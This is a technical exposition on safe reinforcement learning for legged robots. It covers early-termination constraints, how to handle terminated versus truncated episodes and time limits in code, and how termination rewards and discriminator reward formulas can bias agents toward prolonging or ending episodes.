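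The definition and the proof in the original paper differ slightly. The definition applies $r_e$ on every remaining step, whereas the proof adds it once. The proof's conclusion holds in both cases, since applying a negative reward more often only makes a violation less attractive. A more practical gap is that the argument assumes some policy stays within the budget. If none does, the ET-MDP still has a best policy, but that policy violates the constraint, and the designer gets no warning during training that the requirement was impossible.

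### Random outcomes break the equivalence

In a random system, the same policy can stay within the budget in one run and exceed it in the next. Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor, which earns 10 with no risk, or a ramp, which earns 13 but has a 5% chance of an immediate violation. The CMDP allows an expected cost of up to 0.1. The ramp's expected cost is 0.05, so the CMDP's best policy takes it.

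In the ET-MDP, a single violation exceeds 0.1 and ends the episode. The ramp is worth $0.95\times 13+0.05\,r_e$, which falls below 10 once $r_e$ is below −47. The very low termination reward that the proof calls for therefore produces the wrong policy. A mild one can allow too much risk. With $r_e=-1$, the robot would also take a ramp with a 20% chance of violation, since $0.8\times 13-0.2=10.2$, even though that ramp's expected cost is twice the budget.

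A value between −47 and −2 happens to give the right answer for both ramps. But finding such a value means tuning a penalty for violations, which the multiplier in a Lagrangian method does automatically.

A randomised policy causes the same problem even if the system is deterministic. An agent that crosses a hazard in one run out of ten satisfies an average budget of 0.1, but the ET-MDP ends the run in which it crosses. Sun and colleagues' CMDP allows randomised policies, but their proof considers only deterministic ones.

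With a very low termination reward, the ET-MDP acts more like a limit on every episode than a limit on the average across episodes. Sootla and colleagues make this distinction more explicit for the closely related Sauté RL. They prove that the constrained and unconstrained versions have the same optimal policy in a deterministic system. For random systems, they claim only that a policy with finite cost under an infinite penalty is optimal among those that stay within the budget with probability one.

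McMahan and Zhu study this per-run requirement directly and show that a policy generally needs the running cost as an input. Sun and colleagues include $b_t$ in the process but search only for policies that ignore it, which can reduce the reward. Suppose a two-step task has a budget of 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the second step the agent can rush, which earns 100 and costs 1, or wait, which earns and costs nothing. An agent that observes the running cost can rush only when the first step cost 0, earning 50 on average. Without that information, it must always wait to stay within the budget in every run, so it earns nothing.

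Adding the running cost to the state makes the problem larger. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A special case is the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Each reward corresponds to an item's value and each cost to its weight. If the cost only counts violations, though, $b_t$ takes few values and the added state is manageable. Unlike the ET-MDP, McMahan and Zhu's construction removes any action that could push the running cost over the budget. This prevents the violation but requires knowing what each action might cost.

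The guarantee is weaker for agents trained with entropy regularization, a common technique that gives them a bonus for keeping their actions varied. Such an agent assigns some probability to many actions, including bad ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty still makes the agent's best policy safe to within any tolerance above zero that the designer chooses.

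### Loose and tight constraints, binary and budget tasks

Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it. For example, a simulated hopper that has to move forward as fast as possible gains nothing by falling over, so a rule against falling leaves its best policy unchanged. Early termination can still speed up learning by cutting out useless experience.

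A constraint is tight if the best unconstrained policy breaks it. In a maze with lava between the agent and its goal, the shortest route crosses the lava, so the constraint changes which route the agent should take. For the Solo-12 robot, the torque limit is probably tight, because more torque would help it follow fast commands, while the rule against falling is probably loose.

A task has either a binary constraint, where one violation makes the whole run a failure, or a budget that permits some cost. For budget tasks, Sun and colleagues recommend adding the remaining budget and time to the state. In most of their experiments, however, they use a simpler "tightened approximation", which sets the budget to zero and ends the episode at the first cost.

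### How much learning could be saved

Stopping at a violation means that the agent never has to learn about the states beyond it. Sun and colleagues try to quantify the benefit with regret, the total reward that an algorithm misses during training compared with always using the best policy. They take a system with $|S|$ states, $|S_c|$ of them unsafe, where entering an unsafe state costs 1 and the agent cannot get out again. The ET-MDP replaces all the unsafe states with $s_e$. If worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of states, the CMDP's regret exceeds the ET-MDP's by a factor of at least

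$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

If 400 of 1,000 states are unsafe, the factor is $1000/601$, or about 1.66. This ratio doesn't include the steps that shorter episodes could also save.

The restrictive assumptions are that the system is deterministic, the states are few enough to count, and a violation is permanent. The last assumption may hold for a robot on its back, but not for a torque spike that passes in two steps.

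The comparison is also weak. The lower bound on the CMDP's regret comes from a problem with no unsafe states, where every policy is safe, while the upper bound for the ET-MDP comes from a problem with 400 unsafe states. The ratio cannot hold for every CMDP algorithm on any single problem, because a CMDP algorithm can ignore everything that happens after a cost and would then do as well as one trained on the ET-MDP.

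Sun and colleagues also use the same figure for both limits, $2H|S||A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and rewards are at most 1 in size. They cite Wen and Van Roy's *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*, which gives an upper limit of $2H^2|S||A|$ for a learner with no prior knowledge. The longer version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013), describes the problem behind the lower limit, which has $2K$ states and two actions and forces a regret of $2HK$. That is a quarter of the figure that Sun and colleagues use. For a 32-step episode, Wen and Van Roy's upper limit is 128 times their lower limit, a gap far too wide to support a ratio of 1.66.

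The bound also concerns an algorithm that explores systematically, assuming that any untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. Wen and Van Roy give a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, where an agent that explores at random needs $2^{|S|-1}$ episodes on average to find the reward, or more than half a million for 20 states. The deep learning algorithms in the next experiments explore by adding random noise to their actions, so the guarantee does not cover them.

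### The maze and the navigation tasks

The maze is a 16-by-16 square with lava in it. The agent starts at the centre, observes its coordinates and moves for up to 32 steps. It earns 30 on each step at a target on the right-hand edge and loses 0.1 on every other step. Touching lava ends the episode with a termination reward of −10. The learner is a modified version of TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, with an added recurrent network that summarises recent steps.

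| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with recurrent TD3 | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Lagrangian method | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Ordinary TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

The differences are large, even allowing for only ten attempts per method. But the winning method differs from constrained policy optimization in its stopping rule, use of old data and recurrent network, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement comes from early termination.

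Sun and colleagues then tested their method on three tasks with a cost budget. Two come from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks, in which a point or a car drives to goals while avoiding hazards. The budget is 25 for the point and 50 for the car. The third is the task with apples and bombs, which has a budget of 0.1. In all three, they trained with a budget of zero and ended the episode at the first cost. Their method achieved the best combination of high reward and low cost in each task.

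On the car task, they also compared the zero budget with the full version that puts the remaining budget and time in the state. The zero budget gave lower cost, as expected, but also higher reward. The larger state presumably made learning harder, and the agent gained little from being allowed to hit hazards. (A lower termination reward made policies more cautious, reducing both cost and reward.)

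OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark from a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives results for early termination with two ordinary on-policy algorithms and a cost limit of 25 rather than zero. On a four-legged running task with a speed limit, early termination nearly eliminated violations and gave up almost no reward. One version earned about 3,053 at an average cost of 0.4, while constrained policy optimization earned 3,099 at a cost of 14. On a swimming task, early termination earned 39, compared with 65 for constrained policy optimization, and had a higher cost.

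On four of the eight navigation tasks, both algorithms had an average cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation, apparently because every test episode ended when the agent used up its cost budget. The 25 therefore reflects where the episodes were cut off, and the policies might have gone far over the limit if the episodes had continued. Both algorithms earned more reward on all four tasks than constrained policy optimization, which had average costs between 38 and 49.

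### A goal that requires spending the budget

Setting the budget to zero can make a solvable task impossible. In a counterexample from Sun and colleagues, the agent starts inside a rectangle whose boundary is a constrained region, and the goal is outside. Crossing the boundary has a cost of 1, and the budget is 1, so the best policy crosses once and goes to the goal. With a budget of zero, the agent could not reach the goal without violating the constraint.

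If episodes end at the first cost, every crossing ends the episode, so the agent never takes a step outside the rectangle or receives the goal's reward, however long it trains. The best it can do is stay inside. The full ET-MDP handles the task correctly because a running cost of 1 does not exceed a budget of 1, so the episode continues after the crossing.

Sun and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in practice, and their three budget tasks do not contain one. But a legged robot could easily face one. Suppose it can climb onto a platform only by overloading a knee for two steps, which its gears can tolerate. A zero-tolerance rule would end every attempt halfway up. A designer can check for this beforehand by asking whether any acceptable solution involves a violation. If so, the budget has to stay above zero, and the policy should receive the remaining budget as an input.

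### Limited state visitation

Even when a safe route exists, an agent that explores at random may never get far enough to find it. If each random step in a maze has a 10% chance of touching lava, only about 3% of episodes last the full 32 steps. The agent then has to guess what to do in most of the maze. The problem gets worse as more rules can end an episode. Chane-Sane and colleagues, whose robot has more than 60 constraint terms, warn that ending the episode at any violation can be too conservative and hurt learning.

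Sun and colleagues address this with a recurrent network, which they call a context model. At each step, it compresses the states, actions and rewards from the last few steps into a short list of numbers. The policy and the critic each have their own context model and take its output as extra input. The idea comes from meta-learning, where an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Sun and colleagues treat each starting state as a separate task and hope that what the agent learns near one state will carry over to states it has not visited.

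To test this, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary and recurrent TD3 in two versions of the maze. In one, the agent started each episode at a random position, so its data covered the whole map even if episodes were short. In the other, it always started at the centre. With the fixed start, recurrent TD3 did much better than ordinary TD3. The agent's coordinates already contain everything relevant about its situation, so remembering earlier steps adds no information. They therefore attribute the improvement to better generalisation.

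That explanation is plausible but not fully established. The recurrent version also beat ordinary TD3 in 13 of 16 standard control tasks, so it may simply be a stronger learner. Its exact design does not seem critical, since a history of three steps worked well on all the mazes and replacing the recurrent network with a transformer did not help.

### Walking tasks

The walking experiments isolate the effect of early termination better, because Sun and colleagues trained the same algorithms with and without it. A simulated hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid had to move forward, and early termination ended the episode if the character fell. The researchers removed the usual bonus for each step during training because, without early termination, every episode would earn the same bonus whether or not the character fell.

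With early termination, both ordinary and recurrent TD3 learned to move, and the recurrent version learned faster on all three bodies. Without early termination, neither version succeeded on any of them. The rule against falling is loose, so in principle the best policy is the same either way, but the training data are very different. A character that falls after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode spends the other 950 on the ground, and those steps fill 95% of the replay buffer with experience that is little use for learning to walk.

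Early termination reduces the data the agent collects in both settings. This hurts in the maze, where it can keep the agent from reaching places it needs to know about, but helps in the walking tasks, where the lost data comes mainly from positions that a good policy would never enter. The walking tasks are therefore good evidence for ending an episode when a robot falls, but not after a brief torque overload.

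### The missing terminal mask

A designer who copies the published pseudo-code may get a different method from the one in the definition. For each step with a positive cost, the code adds $r_e$ to the reward, stores the transition and ends the episode. It stores no done flag, though, and it calculates the training target for every transition as

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s',\tilde a)$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are TD3's two critics, and $\tilde a$ is the next action. TD3 uses the lower of the two critics' estimates. The target lacks the factor $(1-d)$, so the violation counts as a truncation, and the target includes an estimate of the unsafe state's value that data never correct.

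The effect can be large. Suppose that a robot earns 1 per step, the discount is 0.99, and the critic assigns the unsafe state a value of 100, as it does to similar safe states nearby. With $r_e=-1$, the target for a violating step depends on which version the designer uses:

| Version | Target |
|---|---|
| Definition, with $r_e$ on the violating step and every later step | −100 |
| Proof, with $r_e$ once and nothing afterwards | 0 |
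| Printed pseudo-code, with $r_e$ once and an estimated next value | 99 |

An ordinary safe step has a target of 100, and in the printed version a violation lowers the target by only 1. Physically ending the episode makes little difference to the policy if the target still includes the reward that would have followed.

The error may be in the paper but not in the code, because Sun and colleagues based their code on an existing TD3 implementation that may well have included the mask. An implementation matches the proof if it stores $d=1$ for a violation and multiplies the critics' estimate by $1-d$. Milosevic and colleagues describe this as standard off-policy practice for true terminal states.

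## Handling time limits separately from failures

An episode without a violation still has to end, usually when it reaches the designer's step limit. The program won't crash if the code confuses this ending with a failure, but the learner will get the wrong signal. In a walking task, if the code records the time limit as a failure, the learner treats steady walking as leading to a loss. If it records a fall as a time limit, the fall may appear to carry no penalty.

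### Deadlines and training limits

In 2018, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues separated two reasons for a time limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. Some tasks have a real deadline. A robot in a contest might have 20 seconds to cover as much ground as it can, and nothing after that counts. The deadline then belongs to the task, and the learner has to observe the time left. With a limit of $T$ steps, the target is

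$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends for any reason}\\ r+\gamma V(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In other tasks the limit only serves training. Solo-12 should walk until someone tells it to stop, and the designer cuts episodes short so that it starts again from varied positions. Here the learner should bootstrap from the last state, a method that Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping:

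$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends, e.g. in a fall}\\ r+\gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit}\end{cases}$$

A small example shows why the agent needs to observe the deadline. An agent in state A can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit and gives a penalty of 1 on every later step, so the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot observe the time cannot follow this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

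The gridworld experiment compares both methods with the usual one. The reward is 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move has a penalty of 1, staying put has none, and the episode ends after three steps. The time-aware agent learned to go to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time, and to stay put otherwise. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the larger reward from every position, which is right if the time limit is used only for training.

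The standard agent, which treated the limit as a termination and could not observe the time, always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. Its targets contradict each other. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. From a cell one step further away, the agent bootstraps in two thirds of its visits and hits the limit in the rest, so the value settles at

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1+0.99\times 49)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-1)\approx 31$$

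The true value is 47.5 with enough time and 0 with one step left, so 31 is wrong in both cases. The same calculation gives about 12 for a cell four steps from the goal, even though no agent can reach the goal from there in three steps.

Pardo and colleagues then added the remaining time to the input of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on 19 simulated control tasks. This significantly improved performance and stability. With a discount of 0.99, ordinary PPO often did as well at first but then levelled off, because a better walker reaches the time limit more often and so trains on more of the contradictory targets. With no discount, ordinary PPO often diverged.

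On a hopper task with a 300-step deadline, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This "photo finish" gains distance, and the resulting fall comes too late to affect the reward. A physical robot would still fall. Safety may therefore still matter after the reward deadline, and a designer who needs the robot to be standing afterwards has to specify that in the task.

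In experiments on walking without a deadline, a hopper and a two-legged walker trained in 300-step episodes and were tested for up to a million steps. Partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat ordinary PPO. Even after training in 200-step episodes, the hopper could keep hopping for a million steps, or about two hours.

Bootstrapping at time limits also helped in later work with other algorithms and robots. *Learning to Locomote* found the largest gains with TD3 on Ant and HalfCheetah, the two bodies that reach the limit most readily. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with and without the correction. The correction raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% and greatly reduced the critic's error. They explain that a critic can predict a fall from the robot's posture,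 but not a time limit if the observations contain no clock.

### A time limit recorded as a failure

Take the robot that earns 1 per step with a discount of 0.99 and never falls, so that its state is worth 100. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, a state $k$ steps before the limit is worth only

$$\frac{1-0.99^k}{1-0.99}$$

This gives about 63 at 100 steps before the limit and 1 on the last step.

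These figures assume that the learner can tell how many steps remain. If it can't, and every step of a steady walk looks the same, it has to give them all one value. One step in $T$ has a target of 1 and the others bootstrap, so the value $v$ settles where

$$v = 1+0.99\Big(1-\frac{1}{T}\Big)v$$

With a limit of 1,000 steps, $v$ is 91. With 200 it is 67, and with 100 it is 50. The mistake is fairly hard to notice when the limit is long, which may be one reason it persisted for so long in benchmarks with 1,000-step episodes.

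The equation also shows that the wrong flag acts like a smaller discount. At 200 steps, the effective discount is $0.99\times 0.995$, or about 0.985. The learner then undervalues rewards far ahead, including those it would lose in a fall. It estimates that loss as 66 instead of 99, because its value estimate is 67 instead of the correct 100.

A critic for constraint costs, if the learner has one, needs the same correction. A gait that incurs a cost of 0.1 per step has a true discounted cost of 10, but wrongly recording a 200-step limit as a termination lowers the estimate to 6.7. A Lagrangian method using this estimate could treat the policy as within a budget of 8 when it is not.

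Replay buffers add a further problem. The states in which an agent runs out of time change as its policy changes, so stored terminations reflect where an earlier policy was at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues repeated a gridworld experiment in which a larger buffer had quickly made learning worse. When the agent bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned much faster and the buffer's size had almost no effect.

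### A failure recorded as a time limit

If the same robot falls and the code records a truncation, the target for the falling step is $1+0.99\,V(s')$, where $s'$ is the robot on the ground. Episodes never continue from $s'$, so the critic's estimate of its value is extrapolated from other states. If the network gives the fallen robot about the same value as the robot just before the fall, that value has to satisfy $v = 1+0.99v$, which gives 100, the same value as walking forever. More training doesn't fix the error, because the wrong value is consistent with all the data. If the network instead outputs 120 for the fallen robot, falling looks better than walking.

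The table compares the two mistakes for a critic that assigns every state a value of 100. The advantage here is the target minus the critic's estimate for the current state.

| End of episode | Recorded as | Target | Advantage of the last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Termination (correct) | 1 | −99 |
| Fall | Truncation (wrong) | 100 | 0 |
| Time limit | Truncation (correct) | 100 | 0 |
| Time limit | Termination (wrong) | 1 | −99 |

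Recording a fall as truncation is usually worse for safety than recording a time limit as termination, because the robot may then lose nothing by falling unless the designer has added a separate penalty. Recording a time limit as termination distorts the value estimates, but the robot still loses future reward when it falls.

Some episode endings are harder to classify. The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium tutorial *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. That makes sense if the boundary is the edge of the motion-capture area and the robot could have kept walking. If the boundary keeps the robot away from people, crossing it is a violation, and truncation would let the learner count reward from beyond the boundary. Truncation can also suit an emergency stop, as in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, whose proofs require that stops leave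 the task's dynamics unchanged.

### From one flag to two

The old Gym interface marked the end of an episode with a single "done" flag. An optional entry called `TimeLimit.truncated`, in a dictionary of extra information, showed whether a time limit had caused the ending, but many programmers did not know about it. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 correctly handled the difference between time limits and other endings (DQN is a common form of deep Q-learning).

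Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`, and Gymnasium kept them. The developers had considered a special `done` value that also stored why the episode ended, but old programs would have kept running and ignored that information. Returning an extra value forces programmers to update their code. The developers also considered returning a discount, as Google's TF-Agents library does, but rejected it partly because the interface is meant to describe environments and leave the learning method open.

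In current code, `terminated` replaces the flag $d$ in the one-step target, and `truncated` is used only to trigger an environment reset. If the task has a real deadline, Gymnasium environments by convention return `terminated` when time runs out, and a standard wrapper can add the current time step to the observation.

Mistakes are still possible with two flags, because the designer has to assign each stopping condition to one of them. In mjlab, a robot-training framework, the designer writes a function for each condition, and setting `time_out=True` makes that condition a truncation (mjlab documentation, *Terminations*). If a designer copies the time-limit entry to make a tilt limit and forgets to change this setting, every fall that the tilt limit catches is treated as a truncation.

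Both flags can also be true at once, if a robot falls on the last permitted step. This can happen in Isaac Lab, where the termination manager's source code stores the two flags separately. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) uses the mask $m=b+1-d$, where $b$ marks a time limit and $d$ marks any end. If a robot falls at the time limit, $m$ is 1 and the learner bootstraps from the fall, unless the environment has already cleared the time-limit flag. This should be rare, but a target that uses only `terminated` is simpler and handles it correctly.

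### Multi-step estimates and automatic resets

PPO usually calculates advantages over many steps with a method called generalised advantage estimation. As *rl-triton* sets it out, the calculation runs backwards through the data:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma(1-d_t)V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda(1-e_t)A_{t+1}$$

Here $d_t$ is 1 only at a termination, $e_t$ is 1 at any end of an episode, and $\lambda$ controls how far credit spreads.

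A wrong flag affects more than the last step because credit spreads backwards. With $\lambda=0.95$, a time limit recorded as a termination gives the last action an advantage of −99 and the action ten steps earlier about −54. Training then discourages the last actions of a good walk. Recording a fall as a truncation leaves the actions that caused it unpenalized.

The end of a batch is a third case. Rudin and colleagues collect 24 steps from each robot before updating the policy, while an episode lasts up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. Most batches therefore stop in the middle of an episode, and the learner has to bootstrap from the next state there. It must count the next state's value only once, inside $\delta_t$. Using that value as the starting $A$ for the backward calculation as well would count it twice. Rudin and colleagues found that many older programs had avoided the issue by assuming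 that time limits never occurred, or occurred only on a batch's last step.

Simulators that run many robots at once usually reset each one automatically, which can also make the learner bootstrap from the wrong observation. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes Gymnasium's reset options. In same-step mode, the environment resets immediately and returns the first observation of the new episode. It stores the last observation of the old episode in a separate field, `final_obs`, and the learner has to bootstrap from that. If the learner uses the returned observation by mistake, it gets the value of a fresh start instead of the value of the state the robot was actually in.

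In next-step mode, the environment returns the true last observation and resets on the following call, ignoring the action it receives. That call produces a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. *The Value of Autoresetting*, on the blog pseudo-rnd-thoughts, recommends masking this step out of the training loss. Without the mask, a critic could learn that a robot lying on its back is standing again one step later. (A third mode leaves resets to the programmer.)

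Off-policy learners also have to store the observation from before the reset. Sabatini and colleagues store it with both flags and recalculate its value each time they use the transition, because a value stored at collection time would become outdated as the critic and policy changed. PPO can use a stored value because it discards its data after each update. With this and several other changes, their off-policy learner matched PPO's reward on seven legged robots in simulation, but the comparison does not show how much the time-limit correction contributed.

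Some methods calculate returns by summing rewards without bootstrapping, so they have no value estimate to add at the time limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs the simulation past the nominal limit until the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. If rewards are at most 1 in size and the extra run lasts $n$ steps, the error is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99, keeping the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps, or about nine seconds for Solo-12.

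### How long the limit should be

Even with correct flags, the time limit affects which states the learner visits. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) removed all resets from five simulated tasks. On three of them, none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. They then added random resets with probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per step. On a swimming task, the best reset rate improved the final reward rate by 370%, 465% and 1,384% for three of the algorithms.

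They found two causes. A humanoid that had to stand up stayed in a small, poor region of positions for long periods until a reset moved it out. In the swimmer, one of the measured angles drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, so the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. Converting the angle to its equivalent within a single turn improved performance by at least 347% for the same three algorithms, without any resets. If training works only with short episodes, the designer should therefore check the observations for quantities that grow without limit.

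A time limit can also be too short. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) placed an agent in a large grid, 40 steps from its goal, and sent it back to the start at fixed or random intervals. Moderate intervals sped up learning by cutting off long, wandering routes, but very short ones ended too many runs before they reached the goal. Fixed intervals, which work like an ordinary time limit, gave the largest improvement at their best setting, but their performance fell more steeply when the interval was too short. On a car-in-a-valley task, resets helped only when the goal was hard to find and the agent received no reward before reaching it.

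Their resets never triggered a value update, so they changed the data but not the objective. On a task with a cliff, resets sped up learning without altering the final route. Lowering the discount made the best route longer and further from the edge. Since a mislabelled time limit acts like a lower discount, it could change a robot's route in the same way. The route became more cautious in this example only because of where the penalty lies. In other tasks, a shorter horizon would make the agent ignore a distant danger.

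For a walking robot, the time limit should at least be long enough for the consequences of a bad action to appear. The limit can be quite short if the motion repeats, since the hopper trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for two hours. That result doesn't carry over to harm that builds up slowly. If a motor overheats after five minutes, 20-second episodes that always start with a cool motor contain no examples of overheating, and bootstrapping can't supply them.

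### Finding a wrong flag

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a short automatic test that checks whether the target equals the immediate reward wherever the done flag is set. The test catches a missing mask but not a fall recorded as truncation, because it doesn't check whether the flags are correct.

A designer can test the flags by causing each kind of ending on purpose. Placing the simulated robot on its back should set `terminated`. Letting it stand until time runs out should set only `truncated`, and the stored next observation should show the robot's final standing position, not the starting position of the next episode. Another useful test is to make the robot fall on exactly the last permitted step.

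Another test is to give a reward of 1 on every step, switch off every failure condition and train only the critic. With a discount of 0.99, the critic's estimates should approach 100 for any time limit. If they settle near 91 with a 1,000-step limit and near 67 with a 200-step limit, the code is treating time limits as terminations.

To check whether the code is recording falls as truncations, the designer can restore the failure conditions and plot the critic's estimates over the last second before each fall. The estimates should drop as the fall becomes unavoidable. If they stay level, this mistake may be the cause, although estimates can also stay level early in training.

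Mistakes in multi-step calculations are harder to spot because they tend to produce plausible numbers. *rl-triton*'s developer compares each fast routine with a slow, independent version that processes one step at a time. A useful test case is a short sequence containing a fall, a time limit and a batch that stops mid-episode, with a different value for each state so that using the wrong one changes the answer.

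## Setting the reward for a failed episode

A correct termination flag sets the value of everything after a fall to zero. Whether that discourages falling depends on the rewards the robot would have received by staying up. If its ordinary rewards are mostly negative, zero is better than continuing, and the robot learns to fall as soon as it can. The designer therefore has to choose the reward for failure and the ordinary rewards together.

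### When falling beats walking

Suppose a walking robot's reward function only subtracts points, for energy use and for missing the commanded speed, and the robot loses 1 point on every time step. With a discount of 0.99, walking forever is worth −100. Falling on the next step is worth −1, because the episode ends after that one loss, so the robot scores higher by falling. Adding 2 to the reward on every step makes walking the better choice, since walking forever is then worth 100 and falling at once is worth 1.

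In a task that never ends, adding 2 would change nothing. Every state's value would rise by $2/(1-0.99)=200$ under every policy, so the best policy would stay the best. If episodes can end, a constant $c$ adds an amount that depends on the number of steps $n$ before the end:

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

For $c=2$ this is 2 after one step, about 19 after ten steps and 200 if the episode never ends, so the shift favours policies that last longer. Leaving the rewards at −1 and giving a crash a value of −200 would have the same effect on the agent's preferences. (A similar shift acts as a survival incentive in the random-horizon method of Milosevic and colleagues.)

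Potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward, fails for the same reason. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. The second term is the same for every policy, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the first depends on where the episode ends and can change the best policy. In an endless task, the first term shrinks to zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding a constant 2 to every reward is the special case in which every state has a potential of −200.

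Negative rewards suit some tasks, such as reaching a door quickly, where a robot should receive a penalty on each step until it arrives. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends tuning the value of the terminal state, lowering it when ordinary rewards are positive and raising it when they are negative, so that the agent finishes sooner. Raising the value is appropriate when the episode ends at the door, but not when it ends in a fall, so a task with both endings needs a separate value for each.

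In practice, an average episode length that collapses to almost nothing is the usual symptom of a badly balanced reward. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoid robots, call an agent in this condition "suicidal". Designers have several ways of preventing it:

- **A survival bonus.** *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant positive reward on every step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.
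- **A termination penalty.** Sabatini and colleagues add a large negative constant on the step where the robot fails, and *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) also uses a large penalty to discourage falls.
- **A floor at zero.** *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) sets the total reward to zero whenever penalties exceed rewards. (The printed formula takes the smaller of the total and zero, which would do the opposite of what the text describes.)
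- **Rewards that are never negative.** *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces each penalty for bad behaviour with a bounded reward for good behaviour.

A per-step bonus that is large enough for a trained robot may be too small for one early in training. If an early policy loses 3 per step, a bonus of 2 still leaves it at −1, so it may learn to end the episode by falling before it learns to walk. A reward floor of zero avoids this but discards information, because a slightly bad step and a terrible one both earn zero.

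*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect of early termination on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. Without termination, the optimiser could get stuck on a poor solution in which the pendulum hangs down. Ending the episode when the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians removed that solution. But when the objective consisted of costs, termination created a new poor solution, in which the pendulum moved to the tilt limit to end the episode and stop accumulating costs. A survival bonus or a termination penalty mitigated the problem. The paper suggests combining termination with non-negative rewards by default, for example by turning each cost $x$ into a reward of $e^{-x}$, so that there is no bonus or penalty to tune. However, the pendulum optimisation converged more slowly with these rewards. Costs of 8 and 6 both give a reward near zero, so the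 agent has little incentive to move from one to the other.

A designer also needs to check what reward the environment already gives on the last step. In the tasks that *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses, a failing HalfCheetah receives a penalty of −1 and a failing Go1 robot receives zero, but a failing Ant still receives its bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus its control and contact penalties.

### The absorbing-state bias in imitation learning

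The sign problem is harder to notice when a program learns the reward from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is near 1 for steps that look like the expert's, and these earn the agent more reward.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the reward formulas in common versions of adversarial imitation learning bias the agent towards prolonging or ending episodes, even before the discriminator has seen any demonstrations. These versions implicitly give zero reward in the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. If $D$ is the discriminator's output, the popular reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, while $\log D$ is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it.

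One experiment tested the strength of this bias by training a simulated hopper with a discriminator that output 0.5 for every step. The agent had no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at each step whatever it did. It still reached about 1,000 points per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A hopper that stays up in such an experiment may have learned to do so from the reward formula alone.

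The same bias is harmful if the expert finishes quickly. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing repeats the step from 1 to 2, which looks like the expert's. With the discriminator's ideal outputs and a discount of 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the direct route and about 1.06 for the detour. Even a perfect discriminator would not solve this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers one that gives a reward of $R$ for exactly the expert's action and nothing otherwise. In the same example, moving between states 1 and 2 forever would then give a return of about $50R$, compared with $1.99R$ for going straight to the goal.

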